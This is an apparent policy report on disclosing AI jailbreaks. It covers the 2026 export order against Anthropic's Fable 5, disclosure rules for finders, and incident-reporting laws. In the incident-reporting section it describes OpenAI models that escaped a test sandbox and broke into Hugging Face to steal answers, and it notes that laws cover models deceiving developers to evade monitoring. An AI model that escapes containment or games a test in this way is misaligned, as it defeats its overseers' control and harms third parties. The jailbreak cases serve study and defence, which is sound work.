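Axios also reports that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but what they said isn't public. CNAS writes that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model. If so, the government had evidence that Moussouris never saw. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and it could only say which report it believed had prompted the order.

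On Friday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the company's case in tense calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, according to Politico reporting summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Lutnick's letter then required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

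The 90-minute deadline left no time for a careful repair. Anthropic later fixed the problem with a new classifier, which took up to 18 days. Anthropic could have blocked every request to fix code in the meantime, but that would have disabled one of programmers' main uses for the model.

### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the fullest public case for the order. In a post quoted in New Kerala's *US Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Models Tied to Safety Fix* (2026), he said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. He said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that "Dario refused", and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that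 Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) shows that Sacks based this account on conversations with people inside and outside government and presented it as what he believed to be true.

A reasonable argument supports the demand. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was dangerous and had called for regulation. If the safeguards were all that kept the public from using its dangerous abilities, a credible report that they had failed was a reason to pause first and investigate afterwards. A few days offline would cost Anthropic money and inconvenience its users, while a real failure could help criminals attack banks or power grids.

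A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's first position was that it would do nothing because the issue wasn't real (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The two accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic declined to withdraw the model before the order came and publicly defended that choice, but it may still have been willing to work on a repair. Officials who wanted the model fixed or withdrawn within 90 minutes would have taken that as a refusal.

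Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the threat. That is a serious fault in an order of this kind, but it probably mattered less for the repair, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the technique.

The order also looks odd as a response to a jailbreak. It barred foreigners, though an American criminal could use the technique too. It covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to approved partners. Both features better fit a concern about Chinese access. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.

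Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic says the White House didn't mention Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The government may also have used export controls because they were the fastest legal tool available, so the form of the order doesn't show why it was issued.

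In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." According to S&P Global (2026), he also said the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. It remains unclear whether CAISI had tried to reproduce Amazon's finding before the order went out.

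### Grading the finding under both accounts

Anthropic's draft severity scale, CJS, came out after the dispute, but its four axes show where the two sides disagreed.

| CJS axis | If Anthropic is right | If the administration is right |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None, because weaker models do the same | Large, because the technique unlocks hacking skills that other public models lack |
| Breadth | Low, because it unlocks one kind of routine task | High, because people can ask the model to fix almost any program |
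| Ease of weaponization | Medium: the request is simple, but the test scripts took manual work | The same |
| Discoverability | Low if Amazon kept it confidential, and at the maximum once the press had described it | The same |
| Grade | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and possibly much higher |

The two accounts can agree on ease and discoverability. The dispute raised the discoverability score, because by 15 June news reports had described the request that worked. This was fairly harmless, since the model was already offline.

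Breadth affects the grade only if the gain is above zero, so the result depends mainly on whether the technique could get Fable 5 to find or exploit flaws that other available models can't.

In Amazon's test, as Moussouris describes it, the bugs were known or planted, and weaker models could find them too. The test therefore couldn't show what would happen if somebody used the same request on code with a much harder bug. Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic also says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in the report.

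A better test would use bugs that weaker models usually miss. Suppose researchers collect 100 of them, and Mythos 5 finds 40 while Opus 4.8 finds three. The researchers then try Amazon's technique on Fable 5. If Fable 5 finds about 40, the safeguards have failed in the way the administration feared. If it finds about three, the technique adds almost nothing. Anthropic had all three models and could have run this test, as could CAISI if Anthropic gave it access.

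Sacks found it "difficult to fathom" how a jailbreak that let people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious. He assumes that the jailbreak gave people some gain in capability, while Anthropic assumes it gave them none. Under the rule that stops scoring at zero gain, Anthropic's assumption leads to the lowest possible grade. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic helped write it just after a dispute that the rule would have settled in the company's favor, so officials had some reason to want a scale written by someone else.

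### The settlement

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the order, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. The fix therefore does little to stop an attacker from reproducing Amazon's results. It protects people only if the technique would also have worked on harder bugs, which Anthropic denied.

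The extra false alarms affect ordinary programmers. Moussouris says in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that she had predicted this. She fears that other American developers will adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar orders, while attackers use Chinese models or ones they can download. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests it was blocking, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

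An administration official told Axios that other companies' models weren't considered a threat because they fell short of Mythos. That limited the shutdown's significance as a precedent in June, but more models will pass Mythos's level as the technology improves.

Anthropic also made several promises about future reports:

- Security researchers can submit suspected hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a new programme on HackerOne.
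- A new team will watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic will start temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.
- When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will quickly investigate, notify the relevant officials and let the government test the new safeguards.
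- The government will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas that matter to national security, along with their safeguards and help from Anthropic's staff.

Faster intake wouldn't have prevented the June dispute, because Amazon had already reached Anthropic directly. The promise to notify officials is more relevant, because the government would hear about a jailbreak from the developer, with its evidence, instead of from an investor's chief executive. But Anthropic didn't define "significant" or "quickly". If it grades a finding CJS-0 and tells nobody, officials could be surprised again.

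Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any results from the HackerOne programme by early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the new process works.

### What a scale, a deadline and a referee would have changed

Officials called the finding serious and Anthropic called it minor, but neither had to name a fact that would change its mind. Under an agreed severity scale, the government would have had to say what attackers gained, and Anthropic would have had to show that they gained nothing. But companies and officials can score the same finding differently, so a scale is of limited use without a test that both sides accept.

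Even the 30-day limit that Anthropic is adopting for severe bugs in other people's software would have allowed time for a repair, since the new classifier was ready in 18 days. But software deadlines control when a finder may publish. They don't stop the finder from telling a government, and weren't designed for a government that can order the product off the market. A fixed 30 days would also be too long if criminals were already using a jailbreak to attack hospitals. The time allowed would have to depend on the grade, perhaps with a day or two first for someone to reproduce the finding.

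CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency referee reports of jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, try it on other companies' models and grade it, and the government would match its response to the grade. In June, this would have shown within days, perhaps hours, that weaker models could do the same things. It might also have led someone to try the technique on harder bugs.

But both agencies belong to the government, and CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, so they could be competent referees without being neutral. Moussouris had the expertise and no authority over either side, but Anthropic had picked her, and administration officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Both sides would have had to accept a referee before any dispute arose.

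Even an accepted referee could only have given advice. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the law behind it was never meant for AI systems that the public uses online. Anthropic still complied within hours. A company in its position will usually do the same, since a court challenge takes longer than a shutdown and Lutnick's letter threatened criminal penalties.

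Showing that the jailbreak was harmless wouldn't have resolved the suspicion that a Chinese group had used Mythos. If that was the government's main concern, both models could have been shut down even if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak on the first afternoon.

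## Deciding what to publish, and when

Someone who finds a failure in an AI model can publish everything immediately, tell the company and publish after a delay, publish the finding without the method, or stay silent. Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots within two days of Fable 5's release, while Amazon's researchers gave their report to Anthropic and did not make it public.

If the finder tells no one, the method stays away from people who don't already have it, but the company can't repair a failure it hasn't heard about, and users get no warning. The finder may also be trying to sell the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic has warned that malicious researchers may sell jailbreaks on a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

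### Four things a finder can release

The decision gets easier once the finder separates four pieces of information, because each can have its own rule. For a jailbreak, reasonable rules might look like this:

| What the finder releases | Example | Use to an attacker | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a failure exists | "A jailbreak reported on 3 May gets this chatbot to explain how to make illegal drugs" | Very little | Publish within days |
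| Its success rate | "It worked in 62 of 100 tries" | Shows which model is easiest to attack | Publish once the company has had time to check, with the number of tries and how the finder graded them |
| The method | The prompt, or enough detail to rebuild it | Lets anyone repeat the jailbreak | Wait for a repair, and withhold it if the harm is grave |
| The harmful output | The drug recipe | Does harm directly, even after a repair | Describe it, and leave out anything a reader could use |

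Attackers learn almost nothing from an announcement that a failure exists, since they already assume that every chatbot has jailbreaks. A more specific announcement is more useful to them. For example, researchers often name the type of technique in a paper's title, and a skilled reader may be able to guess much of the rest.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, published its procedure, scoring rules, summary figures and a cleaned-up set of prompts, but reserved the full transcripts for the affected companies and reviewers. The researchers also offered a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the withheld files. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has altered them. The code can't show that the results are real, so someone trustworthy still has to run the attacks. The researchers also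 kept secret which results belonged to which company, so a buyer couldn't use the study to choose a product.

In software security, Google's Project Zero does name the company. In July 2025 it began announcing, within about a week of reporting a bug, which company had received the report, which product had the bug and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, updated on 3 November 2026, listed bugs reported to Apple four days earlier.

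The notices are mainly for companies that build another maker's code into their own products and have to pass on its fixes. Companies that build on someone else's AI model are in a similar position. For example, a hospital whose booking assistant runs on a model with an unfixed jailbreak could add human checks for a few weeks without knowing how the jailbreak works.

### How deadlines affect repairs

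The security argument for publishing is that companies fix flaws faster when the public knows about them, or soon will. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using bugs recorded by CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure multiplied the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. For example, if secret bugs each had a 1% chance of being patched each day, half would be patched after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, that would take about 27 days.

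An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated about the same effect, with disclosure making makers 137% more likely to patch. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

Disclosure was not random, so other differences between the bugs may explain part of the effect. Shape of Code (2016), a software engineering blog, plotted the study's data from 2001 to 2003 and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot can mislead too, for instance if people report the worst bugs privately and makers hurry to fix those anyway. The data are also more than 20 years old.

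More recent evidence comes from Project Zero, whose researchers had spent over a decade letting software makers choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some bugs were never fixed, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team then set a 90-day deadline, and in February 2015 it began allowing up to 14 extra days for makers whose patch was nearly ready. Of 1,927 bugs from then until July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the extra time. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch.

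Makers had reason to believe the threat, because Google had extended only ten deadlines in about 2,100 cases. But a report from a famous team at Google gets more attention than one from a stranger. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

Deadlines can be too short as well as too long. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a planner who sets the protected period before publication and a software maker who develops the patch. The length of that period affects both the speed and the quality of the patch. A rushed safeguard for an AI model might block far too many harmless requests, as Fable 5's classifiers did for biology.

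### Why AI is shortening the wait

Delaying publication protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw. According to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic based its old 90-day limit on the assumptions that a bug could stay private for a long time and that two researchers were unlikely to find the same one. AI has weakened both assumptions, so the company is moving to 30 days for severe bugs in other people's software.

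Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each week of finding a particular bug on their own. They would find it within 90 days about 23% of the time, and within 30 days about 8% of the time. If AI tools raise the weekly chance to 10%, those figures become 74% and 36%, so attackers would usually find the bug before a 90-day secrecy period ended.

In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a May 2026 post to a security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should refuse any embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) on bugs found with language models. Several groups using such models had reported the same issue while the first report was still under embargo. Bachmeyer thinks it is safer to write the patch in public if secrecy slows the repair, because the maintainer can't tell who else knows about the bug and has kept quiet.

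Public discussion works for a bug that volunteers can patch in a few days. Publicly discussing a jailbreak would give everyone the technique, but only the company that runs the model could do anything about it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* includes three exceptions to its disclosure deadline. Anthropic will give a software maker up to 14 more days if it is making progress on a fix. It aims to publish after seven days if attackers are already using the bug, and may allow more time if the fix is exceptionally complex. A policy for jailbreaks would need all three exceptions, and the one for complex fixes would probably apply often.

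### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe ask a more general question, whether publishing research would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends largely on whether attackers would have learned it anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders can find an adequate countermeasure and get it to everyone who needs it. Publishing software bugs often favours defenders, because a patch usually exists or soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same holds for AI research.

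A jailbreak that has no complete fix does badly on most of these questions:

- **Would attackers have it anyway?** Probably, if it combines tricks that already circulate online. A new technique that beats strong safeguards may stay rare for months.
- **Can they use it?** Often more easily than a software bug, since many jailbreaks are text that anyone can paste.
- **Can defenders use it?** The developer needs the method but can get it privately. Users can't repair the model themselves. Other developers and academics could build better defences with it, which is the main public benefit.
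- **Does an adequate countermeasure exist?** Often only a partial one.
- **Can it reach everyone?** Immediately, for a model on the company's own servers. People who have downloaded a model can keep the vulnerable version for ever.

Whether it is safer to publish a jailbreak or report it privately depends partly on how many malicious people already know it. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 20 do, and that the company would take 90 days to block it after a private report. Publication would cut that to ten days but raise the number of malicious people who know the technique to 2,000. Private reporting would then give attackers 20 × 90 = 1,800 person-days of use, and publication would give them 2,000 × 10 = 20,000. If 1,500 malicious people had known it from the start, private reporting would give them 135,000 person-days, and publication would be much safer.

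If one in ten people who know the technique can adapt it to get past the repair, publication in the first example leaves 200 people with a working jailbreak indefinitely, while private reporting leaves two. A complete repair would end the exposure in both cases, but the harm from publishing continues after a partial one, so waiting for the repair doesn't fully solve the problem.

Project Zero defends publishing unpatched bugs on the grounds that doing so barely helps attackers. A typical report covers only one of the several bugs that a real attack needs. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report, and a patch usually arrives soon after the deadline. None of this is true of a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, which can be a complete tool that needs no technical skill and may never be fully fixed.

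Project Zero also publishes the details when a maker refuses to fix a bug, reasoning that the maker has in effect declared it harmless. This puts useful pressure on makers to judge reports carefully. But a technique for extracting weapons instructions is just as dangerous when an AI company excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure policy.

### What researchers have done

In July 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They generated the attacks automatically using models that anyone can download, and found that the attacks also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. They told the companies before releasing the paper and the code. Companies could quickly block the published examples, but anyone could use the code to produce new ones. The researchers argued that any dedicated team would have discovered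 the technique. This addresses Shevlane and Dafoe's question about whether others would find it anyway, but not their question about whether an adequate countermeasure exists.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, followed the software model more closely. The researchers had got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later, on 28 November. Coordinated disclosure suited this finding well because the attack targeted one company's product and that company could block it. Even so, blocking the attack was only a partial repair, because it did not remove the data from the model.

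In April 2024 Anthropic published its researchers' finding that very long prompts could weaken the safeguards of several companies' models, including its own. Before publishing the method, it briefed other developers and worked on defences for its own model. However, Anthropic competes with those developers, so it was not an ideal judge of how much warning they needed.

More recent papers show that researchers still have no common rule. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author withheld the exact prompts because they could help malicious users, but notified none of the companies, reasoning that the general strategies were already well known. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because wording that would help an attacker would also help the companies test their defences, and sending it to them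 privately carried little risk.

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the opposite problem. The researchers emailed Anthropic's user safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May. They also wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers, and one replied. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings on. The researchers withheld the findings for the time being so that the companies could work on a fix, but they set no end date. The paper is dated September 2026, about five months after the first email.

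Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with xAI. In October 2025 he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that Grok had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Ten months later he and Gleave made the episode public, naming the company and the kind of harm but not the method. Readers learned that xAI had failed to respond to a serious report, without the disclosure giving attackers anything they could use. The same description could have been published sooner, which would have been better for users.

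### What companies ask of finders

Private bounties bind testers with non-disclosure agreements. Outside them, companies' terms are looser, but they often leave the publication date to the company.

In its responsible disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a security flaw, or even its existence, until it gives them written notice. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for agreeing to publication. The terms of its security bounty on HackerOne are similar. The policy excludes jailbreaks, which researchers report by email, with no timetable.

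A software maker that hears from Anthropic about a severe bug in January 2027 will normally have 30 days before the details are published. But a researcher who reports an equally severe bug to Anthropic has no set date for publishing, and may lose the safe harbor by publishing without permission. Anthropic could fix this by accepting the time limits it imposes on others, at least for ordinary software bugs.

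Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking has much better terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, that finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and that they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like similar programmes for other dangers, including biological weapons.

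OpenAI requires people who report security incidents through its encrypted form to share the information "unconditionally", which seems to rule out attaching a deadline. Its reporting page gives no timetable for publication. By contrast, the EU's code of practice normally limits how long publication can be delayed for accepted evaluators.

Companies also have a reason not to answer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks, because the record could later help people who sue it for negligence. A report that the company never acknowledges leaves less of a record. Finders should tell the company in their first message what they will do if nobody replies.

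Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that non-disclosure agreements cover only full prompts and harmful outputs. Finders could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is repaired or a set period has passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers. This would keep secret the two items in the table that attackers can use, and eventually release the two that the public needs.

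### For and against publishing at once

The hacker Pliny the Liberator often posts a jailbreak on the day a new model comes out, and keeps a public collection of prompts. In May 2024 Pliny released a jailbroken version of GPT‑4o that anyone could use, and OpenAI soon took it down.

Information about harmful outputs is most useful to the public on launch day, when companies are making their strongest claims about safety and customers are deciding whether to build on the model. A finder who reports privately may be told that the problem is minor, or get no reply, and outsiders can't judge who is right. A public demonstration is hard to deny, and other researchers can repeat it. It also reaches every affected company at once, so the finder doesn't have to work out whom to tell.

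But publishing a method also makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it, before any company has had a chance to respond. If the method works on models the finder never tested, users of those models are exposed too. A dramatic post may gain the finder followers whether or not it is accurate. Pliny's Fable 5 screenshots didn't settle how well that model's safeguards worked.

Most of the benefits of disclosure don't require publishing the jailbreak method. A customer can act on a statement that a jailbreak exists, works in 62 of 100 tries and unlocks advice on hacking. Publishing the method mainly helps prove that the statement is true, and a trusted outsider such as CERT/CC or Britain's AI Security Institute could check the method and publish only the result. If a company quietly denies the problem, the finder can counter the denial without revealing the method, by naming the company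 and the date of the report.

This arrangement needs a referee who will test the claim quickly, and few finders have one. Without a referee, a company can dismiss a finding that nobody else can check. Publishing the method immediately is still hard to justify when it could help someone with weapons or serious hacking, but it seems reasonable when the worst result is a crude joke or when malicious users have clearly had the technique for some time.

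### Screenshots from ordinary users

A person who gets a harmful answer by accident usually has no reason to wait for the company before posting it, although they should report it there too. If a chatbot tells a diabetic to skip insulin, a screenshot of the exchange contains no technique for an attacker to copy, and it may warn someone else who received similar advice. Public screenshots did much to reveal the failures of Bing, Gemini and Grok.

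A screenshot proves little. Anyone can edit the text of a web page before capturing it. A user may have left out earlier messages telling the chatbot to play a careless doctor, or may have asked 200 times and posted the one bad answer. The model that answered may also not be the one on the product's label, as Anthropic said of some of Pliny's examples.

Even genuine screenshots can mislead when people share only the alarming ones. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, users could post 100 shocking examples every day. Those 100 failures may still be a serious problem, but a reader who sees them all in an afternoon may think the chatbot usually behaves that way.

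Users can strengthen their evidence by posting the whole conversation, with a shared link if the product offers one, along with the date, the product and the number of attempts. Journalists can repeat the question in fresh chats and ask the company to find the conversation in its records. A company that disputes a screenshot should say what its records show, provided the user agrees to the release of any private information.

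Some outputs are harmful to post even when an ordinary user received them by accident. These include working instructions for a weapon, encouragement to self-harm that gives a method, and a stranger's address. The user can say publicly what kind of answer appeared and send the full text privately to the company. The user shouldn't save a sexual image of a child or send it to anyone, even the company.

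### A procedure for finders

Five questions can settle most cases:

1. **Is it fixable?** If the company can stop the failure within days, a short wait costs little. If it can only make the failure rarer, the finder should set a date for announcing the failure and treat the method separately, since a complete repair may never come.
2. **Does it transfer?** If the technique works on other companies' models, the finder should tell all of them on the same day or ask CERT/CC to do so. One company's repair doesn't make publication safe for the others.
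3. **How grave is the harm, and who causes it?** When an attacker has to use the method, graver harm is a reason for more secrecy. When the model harms people who trust it, graver harm is a reason for an earlier warning.
4. **Is it already known?** Secrecy is worth little once malicious users have the technique. A well-known type of jailbreak isn't the same as a working prompt, however, and the finder should check which of them is circulating.
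5. **Has the company replied?** A company that is making progress can reasonably ask for more time. If it stays silent for two weeks, the finder should contact a coordinator. Arora and colleagues found that software makers responded more slowly to bugs that CERT/CC hadn't disclosed, so a coordinator's involvement may also speed up the repair.

Suppose a chemist finds a prompt that gets three companies' chatbots to give detailed help with a nerve agent. Suppose also that a parent notices a pharmacy's chatbot recommending adult doses of a painkiller for toddlers, and gets the same answer in 30 of 100 new chats.

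| Question | Nerve agent jailbreak | Painkiller doses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixable? | Partly; classifiers can block most versions | Yes; the pharmacy can switch off dosage advice today |
| Transfers? | Yes, to three companies | Apparently not; two other pharmacies' chatbots answer correctly |
| Grave? | Many deaths, if an attacker succeeds | A child could die, with no attacker involved |
| Already known? | No sign of it online | Other parents may have received the advice without realizing it was wrong |
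| Company's reply? | Two companies are working on it; one is silent | None after a phone call and an email |

The chemist should stop testing once the problem is clear, and should send the method to all three companies through a secure channel, leaving out as much of the chemistry as possible. After two weeks without a reply from the third company, a coordinator should take over. By day 30 the chemist can announce that the jailbreak exists, name the companies and say which have responded. The chemist can publish the success rate once the companies have made the repairs and someone independent has checked them. The chemist should never publish the chatbots' answers, and should keep the prompt private even after the repairs, because variants may still work and people may have downloaded other models that are vulnerable to it.

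The parent should post a warning the same day, without waiting for the pharmacy to reply. The post should include the question, the wrong answer, the number of tries, a clear statement that the dose is dangerous, and a link to reliable advice. The method here is a question any worried parent might ask, and publishing it helps other families recognize the same mistake.

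## When a company must tell the authorities

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, while members of the public who find a failure in a model can choose whether to report it. Most of the developers' duties begin only after somebody has been hurt, so they don't cover most of what the public finds after a launch.

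### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its reporting duty covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large models need. They must report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
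- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of the model causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade its developer's or user's control; or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

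That last condition excludes many jailbreaks. If a gang uses a jailbroken model to write ransomware and causes $2 billion in damage to hospitals, people directed the attack, so the developer could argue that it has nothing to report. But if a jailbreak helps someone make a nerve agent that seriously injures 60 people, the developer must report it.

SB 53 also uses a different baseline from Anthropic's severity scale. It excludes risks from information already available in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June was that other models could do the same things, which wouldn't qualify for this exclusion.

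A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they don't.

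Members of the public can report too, through the confidential online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review the public's. A report must give the incident's date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Someone who got a dangerous answer from a chatbot would struggle to give those reasons, because they depend on facts about the model that only the developer knows.

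### New York, Illinois and the Hugging Face breach

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it imposed no duties in early December 2026. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. But under the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that takes three weeks to determine this could report later in New York than in California.

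A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will take reports from developers and the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. As IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains, the attorney general will enforce the law, and people harmed by a model can't sue under it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, she announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

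In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The paper applies the definition to a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its models, one of them unreleased. The models had escaped from an isolated computing environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

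Nobody was injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to measure hacking, but not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think it is hardest to establish that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials later said the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

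Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions until somebody investigates, even though the report is meant to start the investigation. Their objection seems right, and the problem would be worse for a jailbreak, because the developer may not know who has used it or for what purpose.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

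An incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One victim is enough, and "indirectly" covers harm that results when a person acts on a chatbot's advice.

The EU's code of practice for these developers sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must report within two to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report incidents. These duties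 make it harder for a signatory to claim it was unaware of a failure widely discussed on social media.

Article 73 puts a similar duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* includes incident reporting among the delayed duties.

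According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the same reform makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those integrated into very large online platforms. Grok belongs to both categories.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
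| RAISE Act, New York | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines a year later |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Set by member states | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

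### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

A federal law could override SB 53, but none appears to have done so by early December 2026. On 17 November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed SB 53 as current law, while noting that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. In July, members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER bill, which would combine a federal reporting duty with limits on state law in three areas, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. On 13 November, *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) still described a federal reporting regime as something Congress could create.

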